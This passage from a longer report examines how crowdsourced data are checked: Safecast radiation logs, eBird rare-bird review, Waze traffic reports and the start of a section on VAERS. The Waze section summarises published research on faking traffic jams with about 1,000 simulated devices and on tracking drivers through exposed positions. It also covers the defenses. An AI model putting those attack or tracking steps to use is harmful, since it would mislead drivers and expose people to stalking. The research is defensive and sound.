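A high reading may also come from old buildings. Villa (2019), in *Old submitted logs waiting for approval*, asked about several logs that had not yet been approved. One recorded a maximum of 0.93 microsieverts per hour in the Italian town of Orvieto, and Safecast's software had marked it as a possible radiological anomaly. Villa explained that medieval builders had used naturally radioactive stone. A log from an Alpine village had the same warning for the same reason, but it was waiting because Villa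 had forgotten to fill in some details. Automatically rejecting high readings would have removed accurate information about both places.

The moderator can also question the volunteer. Azby Brown of Safecast once wrote to Yongjin, a volunteer, that most of a log looked fine but a few high points seemed unusual. Yongjin replied that the readings came from a walk and described how the bGeigie had been hanging. The address for the reply did not appear to accept mail, so Yongjin eventually posted it on the forum. Brown could ask about the readings only because the log came from an account with contact details.

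The fourth and fifth rules use the device's history to let moderators spend more time on newcomers and on devices with past problems. But a device with a good history may no longer work properly. The rules also miss readings that are too low, unless they are exactly zero. If an established volunteer moved the detector inside the car, the readings would drop and the upload would probably pass without anyone looking at it. After a nuclear accident, a map that makes a contaminated road look clean could do more harm than one with a few false hot spots.

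Safecast leaves rejected uploads available for download, which makes its moderators' mistakes easier to study than those in most networks. An outsider could recheck a sample and estimate how often the moderators were wrong. Xin used some of the rejected uploads to test whether software could reproduce the moderators' decisions.

### What "zero moderation" meant

Safecast let volunteers choose their own routes so that nobody could accuse it of looking only for high radiation, or of avoiding it. Moderators then reviewed the data the volunteers collected. When Pieter Franken describes the project as having "zero moderation whatsoever" in imaginize.world's *Pieter Franken and Safecast*, he is talking about where people measured.

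The remark is a little too strong even as a description of the routes. In 2012 Safecast began working with local governments in Fukushima to survey entire cities road by road, and it covered Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura this way. Brown and colleagues list Japan Post among the organizations that carried detectors for the program. These surveys were sensible because volunteers on their own would have had little reason to drive down every street.

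Franken also calls the resulting network "kind of" free of bias. Letting volunteers choose where to measure protects the map against a biased organizer, but not against the volunteers' own preferences. They measure where they live, where they drive and in places they are curious about. Abe counted 538,439 readings taken in Okuma, the town where the Fukushima Daiichi plant is located, between March 2011 and November 2012, but several of those months had none. A blank area on the map may mean only that no volunteer went there.

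One part of Safecast has published data without anyone screening it first. From 2015, Safecast installed fixed detectors, called Pointcast, that sent their readings straight to the internet. There were 45 by August 2017, including 16 in Fukushima. They were meant to detect a new radioactive release from the plant, and a 24-hour review would have defeated that purpose. Safecast could more easily accept the risk of publishing a false reading because each detector had a known position and past readings for comparison.

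### Checking volunteers against one another

The automatic rules apply the same limit of 120 counts per minute everywhere. Xin wanted to replace it with a limit that depended on what other volunteers had found nearby. The resulting cross-volunteer method has four steps:

1. Group the readings by place and time. The place is a square 100 meters on each side, and readings belong to the same group if they are close together in time, with gaps of less than a week.
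2. Divide each volunteer's readings into trips wherever there is a gap of at least two minutes, since somebody may have changed or damaged the device in between.
3. Find the lowest and highest reading of each trip. Use all these values as boundaries that divide the group's full range into narrower bands.
4. Count how many independent volunteers support each band, and drop the readings in any band with fewer than a chosen number.

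In the paper's example, five volunteers measured the same square at about the same time, and their readings ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 microsieverts per hour. The threshold was three volunteers.

| Readings (microsieverts per hour) | Independent volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.19 | Fewer than 3 | Drop |
| 0.19 to 0.38 | At least 3 | Keep |
| 0.38 to 0.43 | 4 | Keep |
| 0.43 to 0.50 | Fewer than 3 | Drop |

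A common statistical test gave a different result. It takes the range that contains the middle half of the readings and treats any reading more than one and a half times that range's width beyond either end as an outlier. The test excluded the readings between 0.38 and 0.43, even though four of the five volunteers had recorded values in that band.

The statistical test counts readings, while the cross-volunteer method counts people. A volunteer who stops for an hour's lunch with the detector running adds 720 readings to one square. If the detector is faulty, those readings can outnumber everyone else's and make the wrong value look normal. The cross-volunteer method still counts them as one volunteer. Multiple readings from the same device don't corroborate each other, and neither do repeated posts of one screenshot.

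Software that identified volunteers by account would count a person with three accounts as three witnesses and a group sharing one account as a single witness. In the *Large backlog* thread, Jan Helebrant described such a group, whose roughly 50 bGeigies all uploaded through one account.

The method can also discard true readings. Safecast warns that radiation may differ dramatically from one side of a street to the other, so a 100-meter square can easily contain a small hot spot that only one volunteer has crossed. If three other volunteers agree on a lower level, the method drops the high reading as an error. The first person to discover something always lacks support from other observers, so a network meant to detect new hazards should respond to a lone reading by measuring the same place again.

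### Two tests of the method

The first test compared Safecast's readings with a Japanese government survey. Government teams had driven around with their own detectors and published average radiation levels for the same 100-meter squares. Xin measured the average gap between the two sets of figures before and after removing outliers.

With a threshold of two volunteers, the cross-volunteer method did worse than both the statistical test and leaving the data alone. With a threshold of three or more, it gave the smallest error of the three approaches, but the improvement was marginal. This was partly because moderators had already rejected the worst readings, and partly because squares with three or more volunteers were mostly in populated places with low radiation, where there was little error to remove. At a threshold of three, the comparison covered 351 squares, which averaged only 0.151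 microsieverts per hour.

The second test used uploads that Safecast's moderators had rejected. Sixty of them had good GPS data and abnormally high radiation readings. For each, the software searched for approved readings by at least one other volunteer within seven days and 100 meters, and widened the search to 500 meters if it found none. Only 2 of the 60 had neighboring readings. The cross-volunteer method flagged both, while the statistical test flagged neither.

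Two correct results are very weak evidence that the method works, and the moderators' decisions do not prove that the readings were false. The second test also used a threshold of two, which had made the data less accurate in the first test, though a threshold of three was hardly possible with so few neighbors. The second test does show that comparisons were seldom possible. The method gave no result for 58 of the 60 uploads (97%), so moderators would still have had to examine them.

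Safecast volunteers collected more than 57 million readings in Japan from 2011 to 2016, but most groups of readings came from only a few volunteers. A car crossing a 100-meter square at 40 kilometers an hour leaves about two readings, and the next volunteer might not come for months. Searching further back in time would find more neighboring readings to compare with a new one, but rain or cleanup work might have changed the ground since they were taken.

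The method does at least distinguish readings that other volunteers contradict from readings that nobody else has checked. If a group has too few volunteers, or their readings do not overlap enough, the software labels the data "unknown" and leaves them in place. A network that treated a lack of other reports as evidence of falsehood would discard most reports from places with few observers.

### Agreement with the government's surveys

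In *Validating Safecast data by comparisons to a U. S. Department of Energy*, Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017) compared Safecast's map with an American aerial survey of Fukushima Prefecture from shortly after the accident. The two sets of readings were highly correlated, though the American ones were generally higher. The researchers concluded that the correlation alone made Safecast a viable source for detecting and monitoring radiation.

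That is reasonable for finding out which places are more contaminated than others. It is less reassuring for somebody who needs to know the actual dose, because the correlation would still be perfect if every Safecast reading were exactly half the true value. The gap need not mean the volunteers were wrong, because an aircraft measures radiation over a wide area while a bGeigie on a car measures it along a road.

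Hultquist and Cervone (2018), in *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, also compared Safecast's data with aerial data that the American and Japanese governments had collected together. They converted the units, accounted for natural radiation and corrected for the decay of cesium between the measurement dates, then compared the areas that both sources covered, at several levels of detail. The two sources again showed similar patterns, with statistically significant correlations.

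The comparisons support trusting the overall pattern in Safecast's data, but they can't show how many individual uploads were false, because a few bad logs would make little difference among millions of readings. They also can't show what the map would have looked like without moderators, because although Hultquist and Cervone describe the data as "not vetted," moderators were reviewing uploads by 2017. The comparisons were possible only because the governments had independent measurements of the same area.

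### Public data and private journeys

Safecast publishes all its data in the public domain, so anyone can use it for any purpose. Safecast's *Openness and Data Access* argues that only open data can be trustworthy. Users can download the full dataset without giving their names, or search it by time, location, device and uploader ID. On the older map, right-clicking a point showed nearby measurements, who had taken them and when.

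This makes the data easy to check, but it also exposes the volunteers' movements, because a log records a position every five seconds. If a volunteer's logs often begin at the same house in the morning and stop at the same office, they probably reveal where that person lives and works, so an invented username gives little protection. Later logs can show when the house is likely to be empty.

Xin reconstructed volunteers' trips as a routine part of the cross-volunteer method. The published charts show letters instead of the volunteers' names to protect their privacy, although the original data were already public. The letters were enough for the comparison because a checker counting independent volunteers needs to know which readings came from the same person, but not that person's name.

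Safecast appears to do little to hide volunteers' routes. Its data access page explains how to search for an uploader but does not mention removing the start and end of a journey or making locations less precise. The documentation for its new map lists many features, including upload histories for each user and separate layers for walking, driving and flying, but none that masks a volunteer's location. By contrast, before publishing a route, some cycling platforms hide the places where riders stop.

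Sharing an account can make it harder to identify one person, but the details published with the measurements may undo this. *Can I distinguish devices by number in API search?*, a forum thread about a Czech lending program, includes results for individual devices that show when data was last uploaded and which organization took the measurements. One entry also includes the town and a note that the readings came from a walk.

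Volunteers can protect their privacy by switching on the bGeigie some distance from home, but they have to think of this before they upload. Deleting a log afterwards may not help, because Safecast could remove it from its own servers but could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded.

A Safecast log records the volunteer's own journey, unlike a plane spotter's call, and it is precise enough that someone could use it to track the volunteer as well as to map radiation.

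### The map after 2023

Safecast kept accepting uploads after its main map stopped showing new ones. In *Time needed from submission of bGeigie data until it appears* (2024), a volunteer wrote that moderators had approved some recent logs fairly promptly but the map did not show them. Rob Oudendijk, a Safecast developer, replied in December 2024 that the readings were in the database but Safecast had not updated the map since September 2023. He later gave a slightly earlier date, saying in *You can load the Safecast Map as a layer in QGIS* (Helebrant, 2025) that Safecast last rebuilt the map on August 4, 2023.

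The old map stored its data as ready-made images, which took a lot of computing power to regenerate. Even when it worked, a volunteer had to wait at least four hours to see an approved log. Safecast set out to replace it with a map that would fetch newly approved logs every five minutes, but progress was slow. In *Missing data*, McCormick (2025) complained in October 2025 of having seen no new surveys in years, and Oudendijk answered that the map was "still in limbo."

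Safecast's servers also had problems. In 2025, one discussion on its user forum was about server errors and another was about files that waited in a queue without being processed. The volunteer who reported the unprocessed files said in June that uploading worked again.

By March 2026 the replacement map was online, and Oudendijk was still improving it with help from users. Helebrant liked it but worried that displaying so many points could overload it. Safecast had kept the volunteers' readings throughout, so the new map could include logs that the old one never showed. But for more than two years, someone who relied on the main map could have mistaken old radiation levels for current ones, even though moderators had already approved newer readings.

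## eBird: reviewing a single report of a rare sighting

Most of the unusual Safecast uploads that Xin tested had no nearby readings to compare with, so a moderator had to judge each one by itself. eBird has the same problem on a much larger scale. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology started the free website and app in 2002 for birdwatchers to record what they see. A bird can fly off within a minute of being noticed, and most reports have no photograph, so what the observer wrote may be the only evidence.

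Observers submit checklists that name the species seen on one outing, usually with counts, and give the place, date, starting time and duration. Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026) reports that eBird passed 2 billion observations in June 2025. That August, according to Down To Earth's *The remarkable rise of eBird*, 123,000 people submitted 1.6 million checklists. Reviewers could never read them all, so software picks out the few observations that look odd.

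### The filter

Volunteers with local knowledge write a filter for each county or group of counties. It is essentially a table of the highest count they would expect on one checklist, for each species and time of year. In eBird's example from Lubbock County, Texas, the limit is 10 for Chihuahuan Ravens and 50 for Horned Larks in June. The limit for Common Ravens is zero all year, while for Barn Swallows, which are ordinary summer birds there, it is zero only in winter.

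Suppose somebody in Lubbock enters one Barn Swallow in January. That exceeds the limit of zero, so the software flags the observation and asks for details. The observer should explain how they ruled out similar species, and add a photograph or sound recording if they have one. eBird warns people that "seen well" is not enough. The observation then joins a queue for a volunteer reviewer who knows the region's birds. The reviewer may accept it at once or email the observer with questions. The observation stays off the public maps while it is under review.

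If the evidence is too thin, the reviewer marks the observation "Unconfirmed," a sensible label because a reviewer can rarely show that a sighting was false. The observation remains on the observer's own lists but does not appear in eBird's public data. According to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, a record normally becomes unconfirmed automatically if the observer does not answer a reviewer's email within 14 days, though better evidence can reverse the decision later.

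The limits also let reviewers allow for common mistakes. Beginners in Vermont often report a Red-headed Woodpecker, which is rare there, when they have seen the common Red-bellied Woodpecker. Reviewers may tighten the filter for the rare species during public bird counts, when many beginners take part. Suppose 1,000 people see a Red-bellied Woodpecker and 2% of them report it as a Red-headed, while one person sees a real Red-headed Woodpecker. Accepting all 21 reports of the rare species, 20 of them false, would give a precision of about 5%.

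### A wood-pewee in March

The Vermont center describes a hypothetical report of an Eastern Wood-Pewee, a small songbird, in the last week of March, which is too early in the year for the species. The observer attaches a short recording that sounds like a pewee, and the reviewer accepts it. But the singer was a European Starling, a species that mimics other birds, so the report is false even though the observer is honest and the recording is authentic.

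In a second version, the pewee is real, but the observer writes only "I know what I saw!" and the reviewer leaves the record unconfirmed. In both versions, the reviewer's decision is reasonable but wrong. Reviewers can judge only the evidence they receive, so a mistaken report may do better than a correct one if it is better documented.

### A Varied Thrush in Vermont

The Varied Thrush is a western bird that has strayed to Vermont only a few times, so the filter there flags it year-round. Reviewers want stronger evidence for a bird like this than for a common one out of season. eBird says that reviewers can sometimes accept an exceptionally rare species only with a clear photograph or recording.

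A report of a rare bird is easier to check if the bird stays long enough for other people to see it. If it leaves within the hour, reviewers have only the first observer's evidence. eBird sends rare-bird alerts before anyone has reviewed the report, so others can search for the bird. Once many of them have seen it, later reports need less documentation. These sightings are not completely independent of the first, because people who have come to see a Varied Thrush are more likely to think they have found one. Still, several observers with cameras provide much better evidence than one observer without a camera.

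Even good photographs do not always show which species a bird is. In *Confirmed vs Unconfirmed Continues to Be Annoying*, a discussion among Maryland birdwatchers, one participant mentions grebes at Loch Raven that reviewers could not assign to either of two similar species, despite many high-quality pictures. Maryland's eBird reviewers pass some difficult cases to a records committee, a panel of experts that rules on rare birds.

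Reviewers also consider who sent the report. Cornell's handbook says they may accept less evidence for minor rarities from people they know to be reliable. This saves time, and an observer's past accuracy is relevant evidence, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The Vermont center acknowledges that birdwatchers sometimes argue about who deserves the lower standard.

### What reviewers see and what they miss

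Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015) reported in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality* that the filters flag about 5% of observations a year and that reviewers marked roughly half of those invalid. In 2017, the filters flagged 4,107,757 observations, or 4.6% of the total, according to a 2018 conference abstract, *An integrated data quality system for species observations*. Reviewers marked 42.6% of the flagged observations invalid and accepted the rest. The abstract reports more than 2,000 volunteer reviewers.

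A Florida reviewer told 10,000 Birds, in *An interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird reviewer*, that only a handful of reports arrived each week in summer but five or more often arrived each day in winter. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, and because the review queue normally lists the newest records first, older ones can wait a long time.

The 42.6% includes true sightings with poor documentation, so it is not an error rate. It also excludes the roughly 85 million observations in 2017 that the filters did not flag. If 1% of those were wrong, about 850,000 false observations entered the database without review.

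Henry Streby of the University of Toledo and three anonymous colleagues tested this by sending eBird false reports, an experiment they describe in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, released in August 2026. They set up 196 fake accounts, four in every state except Hawaii. In early 2017 they submitted lists of birds they had not seen, copying about three quarters of the species from other people's recent checklists. Each account then reported one bird slightly outside its expected range or season. One reported a Fox Sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on May 9, just after the filter's cutoff date for the species. When the software prompted them for details, the researchers entered a stock phrase such as "Saw Well."

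eBird accepted all 19,295 of the invented sightings that fell within its filters. Of the 93 unexpected sightings in the published results, it accepted 27, or 29%, and the other 66 never appeared in the public data.

In an experiment by Streby and colleagues, eBird accepted 29% of slightly unusual invented sightings on almost no evidence, which is uncomfortably high. The experiment included no true sightings, so it cannot support their conclusion that eBird would accept at most 29% of true sightings that its filters do not expect. Alexander Lin-Moore objected in a public comment on the study that eBird had kept out most of the fakes it flagged, as it is supposed to. Someone who had really seen the sparrow might have had a photograph, or at least a better description.

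Even that figure is doubtful. The researchers started with 195 unexpected sightings, but the university's ethics board barred them from using data gathered after they had answered a reviewer's email. The 102 missing cases therefore seem to be the ones in which they corresponded with reviewers, which would have shown the most about how well questioning works. The 66 apparent rejections are also hard to interpret, because the researchers say that 34% of the unexpected sightings received no apparent scrutiny, and 34% of 195 is 66. Unless this is a coincidence, most of the "rejected" reports were probably just waiting for review. The 66 reports were still absent from the public data more than two and a half years later.

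The filters do not detect false reports of expected birds, and nobody noticed that 196 new accounts were using only a few internet addresses. For easily recognized species this may do little damage, because honest mistakes are rare and most people have no reason to make up a sighting. Species that look alike are a bigger problem. Streby and colleagues cite a study of two similar flycatchers in which, in some circumstances, as many as 71.4% of the photographs showed a different species from the one reported.

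Two checks can catch a misidentification later, but both require a photograph. Anyone who submitted 100 or more complete checklists in the previous year can report a misidentified photograph to a reviewer. Since April 2025, Cornell's Merlin software has also used AI to catch misidentified birds in photographs, according to the blog post *eBird data will never be reliable for some species* (2025).

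### Reports of something new

A filter based on past expectations works worst for a species that has changed its habits. Streby and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two red birds. Scarlet Tanagers have begun to arrive in an area earlier than the filter allows for, so the software flags correct reports of them. Northern Cardinals disappeared from the same area years ago, but people keep reporting them by mistake, and the software accepts those reports.

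eBird's answer is that a flag is only a request for more detail, and that volunteers keep the filters up to date, in some regions every week. When they change a filter, the software runs all the old records from the region through it again. This is a good answer for the tanagers. Every early sighting goes to a reviewer, who can raise the limit after a few well-documented ones. The public data may lag behind the birds, especially where the queue is long, but the evidence is there for someone to act on.

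This answer works less well for the cardinals. Reviewers could lower the limit if they knew the birds had gone, but they couldn't learn that from the queue, because the software accepts false reports of an expected species without review. They would need a survey that did not rely on eBird. Lin-Moore suggests comparing eBird's data with other records of species that are known to have spread. Doing the same for species that have disappeared from an area would test the harder case.

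The filters can also affect what people report. The app leaves unexpected species off its default list, so observers have to search for them. Streby and colleagues quote a Cornell official as saying that some observers report fewer birds because reviewers have "trained" them in what is supposed to be there. eBird tells people not to reduce a count just because the software has flagged it. If they do, the undercount is as hard to detect as a plane that a Ground Observer Corps volunteer wrongly left out.

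### Estimating an observer's skill

eBird links each checklist to an observer, which lets researchers estimate people's skill from their past reports. Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015), in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, started from the fact that a skilled birdwatcher finds more species in an hour than a beginner in the same place. They fitted a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

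log(expected species) = a + b × h + c × √h + conditions + u + v × h

Here h is the number of hours spent watching. The conditions include the season, habitat, time of day, distance covered and group size. a, b and c are the same for everyone, while u and v vary by observer. An observer with a high u tends to report more species from the start, and one with a high v has a list that grows faster with time. The full model also accounts for observers improving as they submit more checklists.

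The researchers then used the model to predict how many species each person would report on the same one-hour, one-kilometer walk starting at 7 a.m. on September 1, and used that number as the person's score. Everyone they already knew to be an expert scored in the top quarter. When they added the scores to 120 statistical models of where birds live, 93% of the models became more accurate by one standard measure.

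These scores mainly correct for birds that people miss. They help much less in deciding whether to believe a rare sighting, because the calculation counts the species a person reports without checking the identifications. Someone who invented plausible birds could get an excellent score. The fake observers in Streby's experiment would probably have had respectable scores, since they had copied most of their lists from real people.

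An observer's skill can also change over time. Earlier models assumed that it stayed the same or rose steadily with experience. In *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026) let each person's detection rate rise or fall from year to year, since people learn, grow older and start using new tools. The new index of skill improved predictions for most species.

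### Names and hidden birds

Reviewers know who sent each report, so the observer's name could influence them. To test this, Streby and colleagues gave their fake observers names that Americans tend to associate with men or women, and with Black or white people. The ethics board's restrictions prevented them from publishing the results of this test.

Observers are also visible to the public, because checklists are public by default and eBird ranks its users against one another. Some employers in bird research now ask applicants for their eBird profiles, according to Streby and colleagues, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Until 2023, users who wanted to leave could delete their observations but not their accounts.

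An observer can hide a whole checklist, but this also keeps its sightings out of the public data. Other users can't see unconfirmed records, which gives observers some protection from embarrassment. eBird hides sightings of "Sensitive" species from its public maps, presumably because an exact location could help someone disturb or capture the birds. This doesn't protect the observers, whose public checklists of ordinary species still show where they were and when.

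## Waze: invented traffic reports and tracked drivers

Waze, a navigation app, had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. It has to publish their reports quickly, because a warning about a crash is of little use an hour later. But it had no reliable way to tell whether a driver was really on the road. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes running 1,000 fake drivers on Waze from a single computer, compared with the 196 fake accounts that Streby and colleagues used to test eBird.

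### How drivers' data reaches the map

Waze calculates how fast traffic is moving from the positions that phones running the app send automatically. Drivers can also report accidents, road closures, hazards and police cars, and can add a short note and a photo. Waze merges reports of the same kind of event at the same place and shows the event to other drivers heading that way.

As those drivers get close, the app asks them to thank the reporter or mark the event as "not there." Wang and colleagues found that an event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two drivers in a row marked it "not there." This is a quick form of corroboration, like a second Ground Observer Corps post calling in the same plane. But it happens after Waze has published the report, so it can't protect the first drivers who see a false one.

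Waze also scores reports. *Emergency Incident Detection from Crowdsourced Waze Data using Bayesian Information Fusion* (Senarath, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2020) describes a confidence score from 0 to 10, based on other users' reactions to the report, and a rating from 1 to 6 for the sender's credibility. Waze combines the two into a reliability score from 1 to 10.

### A thousand cars on an empty road

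In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many people by running false accounts or devices. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote software that imitated the Waze app and sent invented positions. Waze treated each copy of the software as a separate driver.

One fake device could place a false accident, hazard or road closure anywhere on the map. Other fake devices could then simulate driving past and thank the first one for its report, which kept the event on the map. Google Maps also displayed false accidents from Waze about two minutes later, without checking them.

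False traffic jams were a more serious problem, because Waze automatically sends drivers on a detour when it expects the detour to be faster. On an empty road, one slow fake car was enough to create a jam. On a road with real Waze users, the attacker had to outnumber them. From their tests, Wang and colleagues inferred roughly how Waze combined the speeds of a slow group and a fast group:

estimated speed = (speed of larger group × cars in larger group + average speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) ÷ total cars

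If two real drivers are doing 65 miles an hour on a highway and one fake car is doing 10, the ordinary average is 47, but the formula gives 59, so the fake car has little effect. With two fake cars and one real one, the ordinary average is 28 and the formula gives 16. Waze showed a highway as congested when the speed was below 40. Favoring the majority is a sensible way to discount one odd reading, but it lets anyone who can create more fake cars than there are real drivers control the map.

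The 1,000 fake cars made Waze show a jam on a remote Texas highway for an hour. The researchers worked in the middle of the night on roads with no other Waze users for miles, and stopped two tests when real users came near. These precautions were right, but they meant the researchers never measured how many real drivers would follow a false detour. In a separate test, three slow fake cars kept a jam showing for 50 minutes despite two fast cars, although the fast cars were also fake.

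Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues at the Technion in Israel had already shown that such attacks were possible. *Exploiting Social Navigation* describes how they created false traffic jams using fake drivers that had built up good reputations. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an account belongs to a real person.

### Following a driver

Waze showed its users the positions of nearby drivers. An account could request these positions for any part of the map, so a fake driver could watch a real one without appearing to be nearby.

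Wang and colleagues tested this tracking method on one of their own phones and, more extensively, on a simulated car that followed realistic routes. They captured 16 of the 18 positions the car sent on a 35-minute trip through Los Angeles, and 19 of 20 on a 40-minute highway trip. They followed the car to its destination both times.

They could also recognize the same driver on different days. Waze gave each driver a new ID for every session, but it also revealed the second the driver had opened the account, and that timestamp never changed. Even without it, someone could wait for the driver's icon to reappear near the driver's home.

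The journalist Kashmir Hill let the team track her for three days in 2016, Fortune (2016) reported. Waze replied, in a statement quoted by NoCamels, that she had made this much easier by giving the researchers her username and location. Hill conceded this in Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack that let researchers track*, but was surprised that knowing where she lived or worked would be enough. Her answer is stronger, since a stalker often knows where the victim lives. Waze also said that the icons did not show drivers in real time, according to Mobile World Live, but a delayed record still shows where somebody went.

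Drivers could avoid this by making themselves invisible, but then they couldn't send reports. The app also made them visible again each time they opened it.

### Meetings between real phones

It is hard to verify one phone at a time, because whoever controls a phone can forge most of what it sends. Wang and colleagues proposed checking phones against one another instead. Real cars pass other real cars all the time, while a simulated car can't physically meet anyone. Their defense has five steps:

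1. When two phones seem to be within about 80 meters of each other, Waze gives one of them a random code, which the phone broadcasts as the name of a Wi-Fi network.
2. The other phone sends back the code it picked up. This shows that it was close enough to receive the signal.
3. Waze records a link between the two phones and gives it more weight each time they meet.
4. A few trusted locations, such as hotels with known public Wi-Fi, join the network too. A phone that connects to Waze from one of them gets a link to it.
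5. An algorithm called SybilRank calculates where short random walks from the trusted locations are likely to end, with heavier links more likely to be followed. It divides each device's result by the device's number of links, adjusted for weight, and treats the lowest scores as the most suspicious.

An attacker can freely link fake devices to one another, but linking them to real drivers takes a physical phone and someone to drive it around. If 1,000 fake devices all connect to the rest of the network through one phone, a walk from a hotel can reach them only through that phone, and most walks will end somewhere else.

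The second phone picked up the code over Wi-Fi 98% of the time when the two cars were traveling at about 65 miles an hour and less than 80 meters apart.

The researchers tested the rest of the defense in a simulation with 10,000 real drivers. They measured how often SybilRank rated a randomly chosen fake device as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect ranking would score 100%, and guessing 50%.

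| Fake devices | Physical phones linking them to real drivers | Fake device ranked as more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | More than 98% |
| 1,000 | At least 500 | About 50% |

An attacker would need to drive around with at least 500 phones to hide 1,000 fake devices completely, which would deter pranksters and most criminals. But the defense works less well against small groups of fake devices, and a small group is enough on a quiet road.

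The results also depend on an unusually high share of fake devices, about one in 11 in the main simulation. To estimate error rates, the researchers labeled the lowest-ranked 10% of devices as fake. If only 1% of devices were fake, the same cutoff would mislabel at least nine real drivers for every fake one it caught, however good the ranking was. The researchers suggest that Waze could choose a better cutoff by examining accounts by hand.

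Wang and colleagues also simulated the drivers' meetings, because they knew of no suitable public data on people's movements and decided against collecting it from Waze for privacy reasons. Real networks may contain many honest people who look suspicious, such as new users and people who drive on empty roads. *Ghost Riders*, a later paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues, suggests giving new accounts less influence over traffic estimates until they have made some links, rather than banning them. This is a sensible compromise, though it would also reduce the influence of the only driver on a remote road.

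### Scoring reports and reporters

The Wi-Fi exchange can show that one phone was near another, but not that its owner saw a crash, so a real driver can still report a crash that never happened.

Barnwal and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Reliability of Vehicular Participatory Sensing Network*, proposed a Bayesian model that automatically assigns a confidence score to reported events. The service can then filter out false reports, whether the driver was mistaken or wanted a reward for taking part. The researchers used Waze alerts to test the model and, after simulations, judged it "relatively accurate."

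A Bayesian score starts with the chance of an event before anyone reports it and revises that chance as reports arrive. Senarath and colleagues later developed their own version for Waze accident reports. They divide each report's reliability score by 10 and treat the result, p, as the probability that the report is true. In terms of odds, their formula is:

odds of a crash = starting odds × p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) × p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂) × …

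If the chance of a crash at some place and hour is 2% and each report has a reliability of 7, one report raises the chance to about 5%, three raise it to 21%, and six to 77%. A report with a reliability of 5 doesn't change the chance, and one below 5 lowers it.

The multiplication assumes that the reports are independent. If one person sent all six from different accounts, the formula would still give 77%. That makes a Bayesian score very vulnerable to a Sybil attack unless something else establishes that the reporters are separate people.

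Senarath and colleagues compared their method with official crash records from Nashville, Tennessee, for the last three months of 2019. The data included 33,218 Waze accident reports and 2,878 official records. The best version of the method found 70% of the recorded crashes that it could have detected, and 36% of the crashes it detected matched an official record. For a simpler method, which used only the number of reports and their average reliability, the figures were 68% and 34%, so the extra mathematics helped only a little.

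The 36% figure probably understates precision, because a minor collision may never get an official record. The method also detected crashes an average of about six minutes before they appeared in the official system.

Other researchers have focused on reporters' records. *QnQ*, by Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a week of Waze data in which most users sent about three reports but a few sent between 600 and 1,000. Waze evidently measured quality but based rewards on the number of reports, since the most active users received the largest rewards even though their ratings were very low, in some cases zero.

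Bhattacharjee and colleagues also explain why agreement between reports can be misleading. When a group invents a crash, honest drivers elsewhere have nothing to report, so all the reports agree. Ratings from passing drivers help, but many scoring systems are based mainly on the proportion of positive ratings, so an event with 3 positive ratings out of 7 scores almost the same as one with 30 out of 70, although 3 are much easier to fake. The *QnQ* model gives more credit to events with more ratings. This helps if each rating comes from a different person, but someone with 1,000 fake devices can produce 30 ratings almost as easily as 3.

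*Publish or Drop Traffic Event Alerts?*, by Barnwal, Ghosh and colleagues, therefore adds a check on the reporter's location to a reputation score. Both this paper and *QnQ* mention a Sybil attack on Waze in Israel, but they cite the Technion experiment, which is evidence that such attacks were feasible but not that criminals were carrying them out.

### What Waze changed

Waze made its biggest privacy improvement by collecting less data. The app stopped sending positions when the user was not driving, and Waze began to hide where trips started and ended. The researchers estimated that this cut the available location data for a typical user to about a tenth. *Ghost Riders* dates the change to October 2015, while the earlier paper links it to an update in April 2016. Safecast's volunteers appear to lack protection for the start and end points of their trips.

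After the publicity about Hill, Waze turned off the social features in old versions of the app and disguised the data that newer versions exchanged with its servers. The researchers decoded the new format within a day. Waze started working with them in May 2016 and later removed usernames and account-opening times from the information it showed about other drivers. This made it very difficult to follow a driver from one trip to the next, but drivers could still be tracked during a trip.

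Waze also began to require text-message verification before an account could see identifying information about nearby drivers. Wang and colleagues bypassed this with a temporary phone number. They also recommended their own defense to Waze, but *Ghost Riders* does not report that Waze adopted it.

### Proving that a reporter is a separate person

Each of these defenses against fake drivers needs information about real drivers. A text message check needs a phone number, which for most people can be traced to a name. Ben Sinai and colleagues concluded that an effective defense would probably need additional information from mobile phone companies. A reputation score must link a person's reports over time, and Barnwal and colleagues criticize some reputation systems for requiring regular monitoring of people's locations.

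The codes in the Wi-Fi defense are random, so a stranger who picks one up can't use it to identify the sender, but Waze would know which two accounts had exchanged it. After a few months, Waze would have a record of who had been near whom, which could be more revealing than a phone number.

Loosening these requirements would protect both honest reporters and attackers. Drivers who could report while invisible would be safer from stalkers, but a thousand fake drivers would also be harder to detect. The problem is harder for reports about chatbots, because users don't physically encounter each other as drivers do, and AI can word every false report differently.

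A network can at least hide identifying information from other users, as Waze did when it stopped showing usernames. This protects drivers from stalkers, but a reporter who fears the organization running the network would also need a way to prove to it that they are a different person from the other reporters without revealing who they are.

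## The US vaccine reporting system: accepting every report

Waze publishes a driver's report within minutes and relies on other drivers to correct it. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the US government uses to watch for vaccine side effects, also accepts reports first and checks them later. Bystanders usually can't confirm an illness after a vaccination, so analysts look for patterns across many reports, and staff ask for medical records in serious cases.

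The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run VAERS together since 1990. They need it because clinical trials are too small to find rare side effects. Morris (2025), in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System*, gives the example of a trial with 20,000 people in each group. If an illness normally affects one person in 10,000, the trial could reliably detect a side effect only if the vaccine made the illness more than seven times as common.

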